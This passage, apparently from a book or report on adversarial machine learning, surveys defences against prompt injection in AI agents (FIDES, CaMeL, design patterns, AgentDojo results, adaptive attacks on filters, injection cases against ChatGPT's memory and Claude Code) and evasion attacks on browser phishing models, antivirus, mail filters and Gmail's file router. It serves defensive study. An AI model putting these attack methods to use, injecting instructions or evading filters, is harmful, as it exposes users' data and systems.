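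### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the planner chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan at the start. Software hides only the parts of a result that are less trusted than what the planner has already read, storing them under names as Willison's controller does. The planner might therefore see an email's date but not its text.

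Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label lists who could have written the data, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result's integrity label lists everyone who could have written either piece, and its confidentiality label lists only the people who may read both. If Anna and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Carol may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

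Before each tool call, software checks these labels against two kinds of policy. An integrity policy allows an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. A confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data to a group of recipients $R$ only if they are all among the data's permitted readers $S$, so $R \subseteq S$. The confidentiality policy alone wouldn't stop the fraudster from triggering an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal. Developers can relax the integrity policy, for instance by requiring that the recipient of a message be trusted but allowing the message itself to contain text from the web.

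Some tasks are impossible if the planner learns nothing from what the agent reads. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of her last three emails requests a meeting. FIDES has the quarantined model answer only yes or no, and the planner may see the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them. A fraudster can still cause a false yes and fill in the details of a fake meeting, but a single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction to forward the clerk's email.

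Costa and colleagues prove that these checks control the data an agent passes on directly. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. If the agent sends a message only when a secret document contains a certain name, anyone who sees the message learns that the name is there.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) catalogue such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The designs share the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

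| Pattern | How the agent works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | Fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Has a separate model read each document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
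| Dual LLM | Uses Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Change what the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | Writes a whole program first, as CaMeL does | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Deletes the user's request before writing the answer | Influence the first step, such as which database query to run |

Context minimisation protects an agent against malicious instructions from its own user. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the chatbot turns the request into a database query, deletes the request from its context, and writes its reply from the query's results.

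A fixed plan protects very little if the tools it uses are too general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that tidies up files and commits to using two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Injected text could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. In their better design, a separate model looks at each file and returns only a category, so a malicious file can affect only its own destination.

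They work through ten applications like this without building or attacking any of them. For an email and calendar assistant, they expect a fixed plan to reduce its usefulness only slightly, because the choice of steps should very rarely depend on an email's contents. But some plans need to be flexible. To tell the clerk's regular collaborators about her holiday, the agent has to send an unknown number of messages to people whose names it doesn't yet know.

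### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 36 goals for an attacker, who plants instructions in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues paired every task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, with completion rates averaged over the four environments.

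| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84.3% | 72.0% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 41.9% | 39.2% | 0 |
| Agent that hides all untrusted data, no policy checks | 46.5% | 43.6% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 60.6% | 51.9% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50.0% | 50.2% | 0 |

Without policy checks, FIDES allowed 21 successful attacks because nothing stopped the planner from reading hidden data and then continuing. A simpler defence, which asks the model at the start to discard the tools it won't need, allowed 20.

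Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same policy checks. But it completed 34 points fewer than an agent without any checks, which is what most people would be replacing. The gap shrinks with a better planner. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, FIDES without policy checks came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent.

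The break-even reasoning for robust models applies here too. Suppose one task in a hundred contains an attack that would succeed against the ordinary agent. FIDES with GPT-4o is then worth using if a successful attack does more harm than about 35 unfinished tasks. Forwarded password resets could easily do that much harm to the refund office, but an agent that only sorts newsletters probably couldn't.

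The zeros in the table depend on some favourable choices. The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but no real office has a list of the data types that attacks will use. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks. Costa and colleagues reclassified such cases after inspecting them, for example because the policy allowed the message or because the attack only altered some text. Altered text could still cause harm, for example if a clerk acts on a false summary.

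The design of FIDES prevents it from completing some tasks. Costa and colleagues classified a task as data-dependent if the right sequence of steps depends on what the agent reads. Such tasks made up 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The workspace figure supports the view that email assistants can manage with fixed plans. An agent that pays whatever bills arrive needs a different safeguard, such as a limit on each payment.

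In a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers wrote that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. They also wrote that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection, because someone has to write and maintain the policies.

### Adaptive attacks on filters and trained resistance

Most other defences try to make the model ignore injected instructions, or use a filter to catch them. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how quickly adaptive attackers can find it. They attacked twelve defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and improved the text. They also ran a competition in which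 more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

- Three defences reworded or rearranged the model's instructions. Two of them had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- Three trained the model on examples of attacks. One of these had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack reached 96%.
- Four were filters that flag suspicious text. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.
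- Two relied on a secret test that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Against one of them, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let those attacking filters see the filter's confidence score. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and didn't measure how much effort it took. A fraudster who gets no reply to his emails learns much less from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attacks, so a filter can still reduce the number of attacks that reach an agent.

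None of the twelve defences fixed a plan in advance or tracked where data came from. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES against standard attacks, a kind of test that Nasr and colleagues consider misleading. The objection carries less weight for FIDES because its policy check never reads the attacker's text, so better wording can't help an attack pass the check. An adaptive attacker would look for a wrong label, a tool without a policy or a bug in the software. Five of CaMeL's developers also worked on the study by Nasr and colleagues, so they have the expertise to run such a test.

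### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that the model inside an agent deserves no more trust than an unknown program on a computer. A reference monitor, a separate piece of software, should check every action the model requests against an explicit policy. The paper takes five principles from older work on computer security:

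- Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions that its task requires.
- Tamper resistance means that an attacker can't alter the reference monitor, the policy or anything else that security depends on.
- Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request, with no way round it.
- Secure information flow means that the system also controls where data goes after the agent has obtained it.
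- The "human weak link" principle means designing for users who approve the wrong request and administrators who write a bad policy.

The paper applies these principles to eleven attacks on real products. In one, text on a website or in a document planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker, hidden in the address of an invisible image, much as Willison had warned in 2023. In another, instructions hidden in a code file got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to leak secret keys. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its exceptions included a harmless-looking network command. This exception was a failure of the policy. A planner that had never read the file would not have issued the command.

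According to the paper's summary, all eleven attacks violated secure information flow, six violated least privilege, three violated complete mediation, two involved tamper resistance, and two involved human error. The classification is somewhat loose. The summary lists two principles for an attack on Cursor, a code editor, while the detailed account lists four. Like the case reviews by Raff and colleagues, the classification is expert judgement after the fact. Some of the remedies are also incomplete, according to the paper. For example, it recommends cleaning the links that Microsoft's Copilot produces, but nobody can list every safe web address.

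*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds to the objections that better models will make such controls unnecessary and that the controls take engineering time and reduce usefulness. It accepts that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks. But an instruction in ordinary language can be ambiguous about what it authorises, and a model may respond differently to the same request on another day or after a small change in the input. A written policy gives the same answer each time, and tightening it never permits something it used to forbid. The paper also addresses the objection that capable models will find holes in whatever confines them. It attributes recent failures to incomplete enforcement, such as a shared service that could reach the internet on an agent's behalf.

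Google and Microsoft have published the code for CaMeL and FIDES, respectively. According to the same paper, Claude Code now uses a looser combination of a model that assesses each action, permission rules, and an optional sandbox that restricts what the agent's commands can reach on the computer. The model's assessment can be wrong in the ways that Nasr and colleagues demonstrated, but the permission rules and the sandbox don't depend on it.

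### Agents that operate a computer

An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard normally looks at the screen before every action, which makes planning in advance much harder. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL so that the planner writes a plan with many branches before it sees the screen. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks the description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter follows the yes or no branch. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

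The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model and improves that of a small open model by up to 19%. Both figures count a task as completed if any of several attempts succeeds. The 57% comes from 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence. With the defence, it completed 62 of them within five attempts but only 31, or 28%, on the first. For the small model, the undefended agent scored 24.4%. The defended agent scored 29.0% with three attempts and, counted the same way, 22.0% with one. To get the higher figures in practice, someone would have to recognise which attempt succeeded, and a failed attempt may do something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

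The design used 1.88 times as many tokens (units of text) as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many as the undefended agent, because it calls the planner again with the full history at every step. The number of tokens determines the price of running a model, so fixing the plan at the start saves a lot of money on long tasks compared with calling the planner at every step.

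Policies are hard to apply here because a click has no fixed meaning, so Foerster and colleagues left them out of their tests. The same click could log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. This leaves room for an attack they call branch steering, in which the attacker makes the quarantined model misjudge the screen so that the interpreter takes a branch the attacker prefers. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan contained a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

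Comparing the screen with the page's code caught the fake banner in simple image advertisements but not in interactive ones, whose code the advertiser also controls. Checking with a second, independent model didn't reliably separate fake banners from real ones. It also failed against an evasion attack that altered the advertisement's pixels, even at a setting that raised many false alarms. A quarantined model that resisted such changes would help, because the agent's next click depends directly on that model's output. The attacker can still choose only among actions already in the plan, and steering a money transfer would require several coordinated deceptions.

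### Who writes the policy, and who approves the exceptions

CaMeL and FIDES depend on good policies, which are harder to write for an agent than for a phone app. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job changes with every request. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" also depend on words that software can't define precisely. A language model could translate the clerk's wishes into a formal policy, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can yet guarantee the translation is correct. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) write in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that existing permission systems for agents are hard to compare because they have no common formal basis.

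Labels can also become useless over time. When a model reads ten documents and writes a paragraph, nobody can reliably tell which documents influenced the paragraph, so it gets the labels of all ten. After enough steps, almost everything the agent handles is labeled both confidential and untrusted, and the policy blocks nearly every action.

Designers usually deal with blocked actions by having the system ask the user for approval. Willison expects people to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and some turn these requests off. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had disabled confirmation for the tool involved or let the editor run without asking.

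A good policy reduces this problem by having the agent ask less often. Suppose the clerk's agent sends 40 emails a day, 38 of them to people in her address book. If it asks her only about the other two, rather than all 40, she is more likely to read each request properly. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if the agent trusts colleagues' addresses, injected text could make it send a colleague a message asking him to approve a payment or ignore an alert.

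Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can have confidential information encoded in invisible characters, so even a careful clerk may approve a draft email that contains it. Ordinary software can remove these characters before the email is sent, but it can't tell whether a visible sentence reveals something the clerk would have kept private.

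## Tests of mail filters, browsers and antivirus products in use

Before an email reaches the clerk or her agent, it normally passes through a filter on the mail service's servers. If she follows a link, a model in her browser may classify the page, and if she saves an attachment, a model in her antivirus program may classify the file. Browser and antivirus makers ship these models to their customers, including some attackers.

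When a model runs on customers' computers, attackers have white-box access to it, and its maker can't count their attempts the way the owner of a server can. Researchers have attacked widely used models in both places.

### A phishing filter inside the browser

A phishing page imitates a bank or another trusted site to collect passwords. In 2016 Chrome compared each page's address with a list of known phishing sites and then ran a small model on the user's computer. The model looked for features such as particular words, links and parts of web addresses, and combined them through 2,130 rules:

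$$L = \sum_i W_i \prod_j V_{ij}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^{L}}{1+e^{L}}$$

Here $W_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, and $V_{ij}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the page shows the rule's $j$-th feature. If the score was 0.5 or more, Chrome sent the page's address to Google's servers for a final decision; otherwise it showed the page. An attacker who could fool the small model on the user's computer therefore avoided the stronger checks on the server.

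Google had tried to hide the rules by storing the features only as hashes, which are codes that can't be turned back into the original text by calculation. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether the code matches. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues hashed words and web addresses from public collections and recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, which revealed 84.8% of the rules in full.

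They then altered 100 real phishing pages. Adding a few features typical of legitimate pages got all 100 past the filter, and so did removing a few suspicious features. The filter originally gave an imitation of a bank's login page a score of 0.9986. Adding six phrases lowered the score to 0.2784, and Chrome displayed the page normally.

Google's developers had argued that attacks on their server-side phishing classifier would be limited or expensive, because disguising a page would make it less useful or less convincing. Liang and colleagues reply that this doesn't hold for a model on the user's computer, because an attacker who knows the rules can pick changes that visitors won't see.

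Google later added a second model, a neural network whose input is a screenshot shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels. Miao, Feng and colleagues, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), extracted this network from the browser and altered 135 real phishing pages that it had caught, and all of them then got past it. Altering a page took an average of 10.7 minutes on an ordinary processor. Shrinking the screenshot didn't stop the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues similarly found that preprocessing doesn't stop attackers who know the preprocessing step.

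The alterations were also hard for people to see. Miao and colleagues showed original and altered pages to 23 computer science students and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students found the alterations on 34% of the altered pages and reported something abnormal on 33% of the originals.

Two simple defences looked promising. After training on 50 of the altered pages, the network caught all of the other 85. Without retraining, it caught 92 of the 135 when the screenshots were smoothed. But the attacks had been prepared against the old network, and an attacker could download the new one and prepare new attacks against it. Miao and colleagues expect this and recommend regular updates.

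### Antivirus programs on the customer's computer

Cylance sold an antivirus program that relied heavily on machine learning. In 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security firm, reverse-engineered the program and found that its model was much more likely to rate a file as safe if it resembled a particular video game. They added text from the game to 384 malicious files, and the program then accepted nearly 90% of them. The text didn't have to be tailored to each file, so attackers could have used it against any customer until Cylance issued an update.

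An attacker may not need a copy of the product. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, used a publicly known malware model as a substitute. They added content from harmless programs to a sample of the Petya ransomware until the substitute accepted it, then uploaded the result to VirusTotal, which scans files with many commercial antivirus products. The number of products that detected the sample fell from 59 to 40.

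This result comes from one sample, although Demetrio and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same method worked on many others. The 40 products that still caught it would have protected only their own customers. These scans checked only a stored file, whereas many antivirus products also watch what a program does once it runs. Adding harmless content to a file doesn't change what the program does, so watching its behaviour is a good second check.

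Raff and colleagues wanted a robust model to be part of the defense for an antivirus product that any customer could take apart. The tests support this view, because the maker can't restrict access to a model that attackers run on their own machines.

### A mail filter that published its scores

Keeping a model on a server protects it less if outsiders can see its scores. Proofpoint's mail filter ran on servers that attackers could not access, but it wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed, where recipients could read them. In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores, trained a substitute model on them, and used it to find out what raised or lowered a message's score. An attacker could use this information to write malicious emails that the real filter would rate more favourably. The US vulnerability database lists the flaw as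 CVE-2019-20634.

Removing the scores from outgoing headers would have closed this route without changing the model, although an attacker could still see whether each message arrived.

### How Gmail chooses a malware scanner

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive for a mail service as large as Gmail. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, describe how Gmail divides the work. (Nasr also led the study of adaptive attacks on twelve defences for language models.)

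1. A quick scan looks for the signatures of known malware.
2. Several programs work out what type of file it is. One of them is a neural network called Magika.
3. A scanner that specialises in that type examines the file.

Gmail uses Magika to identify a file's type and choose a scanner for it. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner built to find something else. Magika is easy to overlook as a target because it doesn't decide whether a file is malicious. Gmail still had good reason to use it, because according to Google, Magika identified file types 12% better than the earlier rules, and 11% more files reached the specialised scanners for malicious documents.

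Google had published Magika, including its trained parameters, and Gmail used the same parameters, so the attackers had white-box access to the model without access to the server running it. They tested it on 1,130 files, ten of each type it could recognise. Changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases when the altered files didn't have to open.

A real attack has to leave the file working, so for seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript, the researchers changed only bytes that don't affect this, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and with no limit on the number of bytes, they succeeded every time.

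Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, so thirteen bytes is a much larger share of what it reads than of a file of several megabytes. The attacker also has little reason to keep the number small, because nobody inspects an attachment byte by byte. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number mainly to compare defences.

With Gmail's permission, the researchers also tried to get a malicious PDF through the whole pipeline. They picked one that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that the signature scan wouldn't stop it, and altered it so that both Magika and older file-identification tools would misidentify it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

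This was a single file, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Removing the extension can also make the attack harder to complete. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, still opened the file as a PDF, but on other systems the victim might have to be persuaded to restore the extension first. A simple rule about file names had forced the attackers to remove something their victims expect to see, whereas the attack that used 13 bytes in a comment did not require this.

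### Six defences for the router

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a private version of Magika that Gmail could use while the public one remained available. They assumed attackers knew the training method, had similar data, and could train their own substitute models. The table leaves out adversarial training, which they tested differently.

| Defence | Attacker with one substitute model | Attacker with many substitute models |
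|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | 35% success with 10 bytes changed | Almost as good as attacking the real model |
| Change the network's architecture | Notably less success than with the same architecture | More success, but no guarantee |
| Hide which bytes the model reads | Much less success | Over 90% success |
| Train the public model to respond differently from the private one | Less success | Far fewer bytes needed for 90% success |
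| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | Not reported separately | 20% success with 50 bytes changed |

Changing 10 bytes of a file had fooled the original model about 90% of the time, so retraining looks fairly good by comparison against an attacker with one substitute model. But an attacker who trains several substitutes can search for changes that fool all of them, and those changes are more likely to fool the real model too. An attacker can also find out which bytes a model reads by sending test files and seeing how the system classifies them. Knowing which bytes mattered reduced the computing the attack needed.

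Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the model trained against changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% for changes of up to 15. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model had trained for succeeded nearly every time. Most common formats leave more than a thousand bytes free to change, so the protection does not justify the lost accuracy. In the cost model of Raff and colleagues, if all errors count equally and the robust model stops every attack, losing two points of accuracy is worthwhile only when attacks make up at least 2% of files.

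The defence that Gmail adopted borrows from AES, a standard encryption method. It splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key before passing it to the model. The private model is trained on scrambled files, so it can still recognise their types. An attacker without the key can't predict how a change to the original bytes will alter the model's input.

AES normally scrambles each block in at least ten rounds, which would leave the model almost nothing to recognise. Even a few rounds lowered accuracy sharply, so Gmail uses only one, which adds less than a microsecond per file. To test this defence, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With this method, changing 50 bytes worked 20% of the time.

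That is a large improvement on 13 bytes and a 90% success rate, but 20% could still be enough for a mass mailer. If he alters a thousand copies in different ways, he can expect the router to misclassify about 200, unless the mail service reacts to the 800 that fail. Changing a large number of bytes at random also causes the private model to misclassify files. Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker who has the key, or who can make a very large number of queries, could still succeed. Their aim was to ensure that Magika was no longer the easiest part of the pipeline to attack.

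### Sending doubtful files to several scanners

Gmail could also reduce the effect of a router's mistake by sending some files to every scanner. Nasr and colleagues tested changes to the model and its input, but not this option. Suppose there are ten specialised scanners, and each uses one unit of computation per file. Sending every file to all ten would take ten times as much computation as sending it to one. If Gmail did this for only 3% of files, the average would be $0.97 + 0.03 \times 10 = 1.27$ units per file, an increase of 27%. The 3% figure is plausible because Google gives it as the share of files that remain unidentified with Magika.

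False alarms would rise as well. If each scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, ten independent scanners would flag about 1%. Using all ten on 3% of the mail would add roughly three false alarms for every 10,000 files.

The harder problem is deciding which files are doubtful. If Magika, the older rules and the file's extension disagree about a file's type, the service can send it to a scanner for each type suggested. Disagreement is better evidence of doubt than Magika's own confidence, because an attacker can search for changes that make Magika wrong with high confidence. A missing extension could by itself count as a reason for doubt.

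Magika and the older rules misidentified the file in the Gmail test, which had no extension, but it still had to open as a PDF on the victim's computer. The mail service could run the same checks that common operating systems use to choose a program, and send the file to the PDF scanner if any of those systems would open it as a PDF. An attacker would then find it much harder to make a file that avoids the PDF scanner but still opens as a PDF on the victim's computer. The service would have to update its checks as the operating systems change, and the checks wouldn't help if the PDF scanner didn't recognise the malware.

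### Chrome's scam detection, on the device and back on the server

In 2025 Google put another model on users' computers, this time to detect scams. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe pages that pretend the visitor's computer has a virus and then ask for money or remote access. PPC Land's *Google uses AI to fight scammers* sets out how the detection worked:

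1. A page does something typical of these scams, such as trying to take over the keyboard.
2. Chrome gives the page's content to Gemini Nano, a small language model on the user's computer, and asks it about the page, including what the page is trying to do.
3. Chrome sends the answers to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which makes the final decision.
4. If the page is probably a scam, Chrome shows a warning.

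A scam site can show a harmless page to Google's automated visitors and the scam page to everybody else. A server can't solve this problem alone, but a model in the user's browser can, because it receives the same page as the user.

The design still shared a weakness with the 2016 filter, because the first step determined whether the later ones ran. A scam page that avoided all the triggers would reach neither the language model nor the server. A scammer could also put text on the page to mislead Gemini Nano, but this prompt injection could do only limited damage because the model just answered questions and the server made the decision.

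Scammers can also test a page on Chrome's built-in model before publishing it. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that any website with an ordinary secure connection can run the model, with no limit on how often. These tests show a scammer the model's output for the page, but not the server's decision.

Google moved the Gemini checks to its servers in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, and Cubbins (2026), in *Google enlists AI to sniff out fake antivirus warnings and phishing traps*. The checks are part of Enhanced Protection, an optional setting. The changes reach more than 1 billion people, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Google Chrome Adds AI Scam Protection for More Than 1 Billion Users*.

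When the model runs on a server, the browser still has to send it the page. *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Chrome can send Google the pages a user visits. It can also send the contents of the clipboard, to catch scams that persuade people to paste a harmful command into their own computer. Scammers no longer have a copy of the model that checks their pages, but Google may receive a private message the user has open or a password they have just copied. Gmail doesn't face this trade-off with attachments, because it already has the mail. Moving an ad blocker's classifier to a server would raise the same privacy problem.

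The 2025 design sent the server a few facts about a small number of suspicious pages, which seems a better compromise for people who worry more about privacy than about scams. It is hard to tell from Google's published figure whether the new design catches enough extra scams to justify the extra data. Google says that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer (Li, 2026, *Google says Chrome’s Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer*). But Hesse (2026) points out in *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug* that the figure compares the average number of warnings shown, not attacks prevented. False alarms would raise it too. Google also released the figure together with the new features, so it can hardly measure their effect.

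Chrome now shows a full-screen warning for dangerous sites and a smaller pop-up for suspicious ones. A mistaken pop-up does less harm to a legitimate website than a mistaken full-screen warning, so Google can show pop-ups on weaker evidence, although some users will ignore them and lose money.

### Counting and punishing queries

The owner of a server can also punish rejected queries. Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

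$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $c_0$ the basic cost of each one, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number that the model flags as bad, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged query, such as a suspended account. They estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flagged picture costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook allowed 1,000 photographs in an album, but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

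Earlier attacks did not account for this difference, and half or more of their queries were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that avoid flagged queries. They compared the problem to finding the highest floor from which a dropped egg survives. Halving the range of floors with each drop is quick but breaks several eggs, while going up one floor at a time takes many more drops but breaks only one. Attackers can similarly make many more harmless queries to avoid a few flagged ones.

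The new attacks needed between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the older ones. The most realistic test used 200 pictures on a commercial detector of nude and sexual images. The older attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the new one needed 311, 79 of them flagged. If each account can make seven flagged queries, the new attack needs 12 accounts instead of 25. The alterations were visible but didn't hide what the pictures showed.

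A determined attacker could get twelve accounts without much difficulty, though the owner could make this harder by requiring a verified phone number at sign-up. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) is more favourable to the defence, arguing that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert defenders. This assumes that someone checks the records and that the queries stand out from the bad pictures other users upload every day.

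Avoiding flags adds far more queries for attacks that have to keep the sum of squared changes small. Their new versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), such attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which may also be costly. Limiting all queries, not just flagged ones, would therefore stop these attacks without affecting most honest users.

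Avoiding flags wouldn't help the refund office's fraudster very much. An attacker trying to get a banned picture past a filter has an endless supply of harmless pictures that the filter accepts. The fraudster's query succeeds only if it matches the stranger, and by then he has what he wanted. Nearly all his useful queries are failures, so a limit of five failures per account hinders him far more than it would hinder someone attacking a filter.

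A transfer attack needs only one query, so query limits don't stop it. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) consider it the most realistic threat for this reason. They think companies can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the model's parameters secret, and can mostly counter repeated queries with rate limits.

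### Is secrecy a legitimate defence?

Several of these defences rely on keeping something secret from attackers. Security engineers distrust such defences because of Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Designs tend to leak, and a company that relies on a secret design may not notice its flaws. For example, once researchers understood how the browser used Google's hashed phishing rules, they could guess most of what the hashes hid.

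The answer to this objection is that a key is harder to work around than a hidden design and easier to replace. Gmail's key can be one of at least $2^{128}$ values, far too many to try. The hidden choice of bytes was weaker because each segment moved by at most a few hundred bytes, so an attacker with up to 4,096 substitute models could find changes that worked for most of the plausible choices. If the key leaks, Gmail can choose a new one and retrain the private model without changing the published method. That takes longer than changing a password, but much less time than inventing a new defence.

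Even so, Gmail's key gives weaker protection than the key to an encrypted message. Anyone who could compare a few blocks before and after scrambling could work out the key, because one round of AES is weak. The defence therefore depends on keeping the scrambled bytes inside Google's servers. An attacker can also sometimes mislead the model without knowing the key, which is why 20% of the strongest attacks succeeded. Putting the same key in a browser or an antivirus program would be pointless, since every customer would have it.

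Fenaux and colleagues measured how much it helps attackers if a company reveals whether its model has any defence against altered images. They ran nine transfer attacks on a collection of 181 image models and found that attackers usually do better when their substitute model matches the target in being defended or not. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack prepared on an ordinary substitute raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best one prepared on a defended substitute raised it by 17.2 points. Tests that use only ordinary substitutes therefore make defended models look safer than they are.

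They then compared two games. In the first, the company and the attacker each choose without knowing what the other will do. In the second, the company announces its choice and the attacker responds. With one of the attacks on ImageNet, a company that conceals its choice does best by using an undefended model about 22% of the time, which leaves the attacker unsure which model it will face and holds the error rate to 36.07%. A company that announces its choice does best with a defended model, and its error rate is 36.41%.

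Being open about the defence raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of benchmark and attack, by at most 1.04 percentage points. If the attacker could also choose the best attack, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues present this as evidence that transparency can conflict with security. The conflict is real but tiny, and a company that gains public trust by saying its model is defended would probably accept it.

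Publishing a model's parameters weakens its security much more than disclosing that it exists, what it does and how it is defended, as the Gmail study showed. A company can therefore disclose those facts while keeping the parameters and the key secret.

Publishing a model also has benefits. Nasr and colleagues could study Magika easily because Google had published it, and they reported the weakness to the Gmail team, which fixed it before their paper came out. Cylance kept its model private but installed a copy on every customer's computer, so researchers were able to take it apart without the company's permission.

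## Tests of driving systems, from single models to whole cars

A self-driving car carries its models with it, much as a browser does. Cao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) that an attacker can buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, as researchers have done with Tesla's Autopilot. But several processing stages separate a car's models from its brakes, so an attack that fools a model may not affect the driving. Results therefore depend heavily on whether researchers test a single model, a simulated driving system or a real car.

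### From a camera frame to the brakes

Most self-driving systems have the same main stages:

1. Sensors record the road. A camera might take 30 frames a second, while a lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points.
2. A detection model finds the objects in each frame and draws a box around each one.
3. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame to work out how each object is moving.
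4. Planning software predicts where the objects will go and chooses a path and speed.
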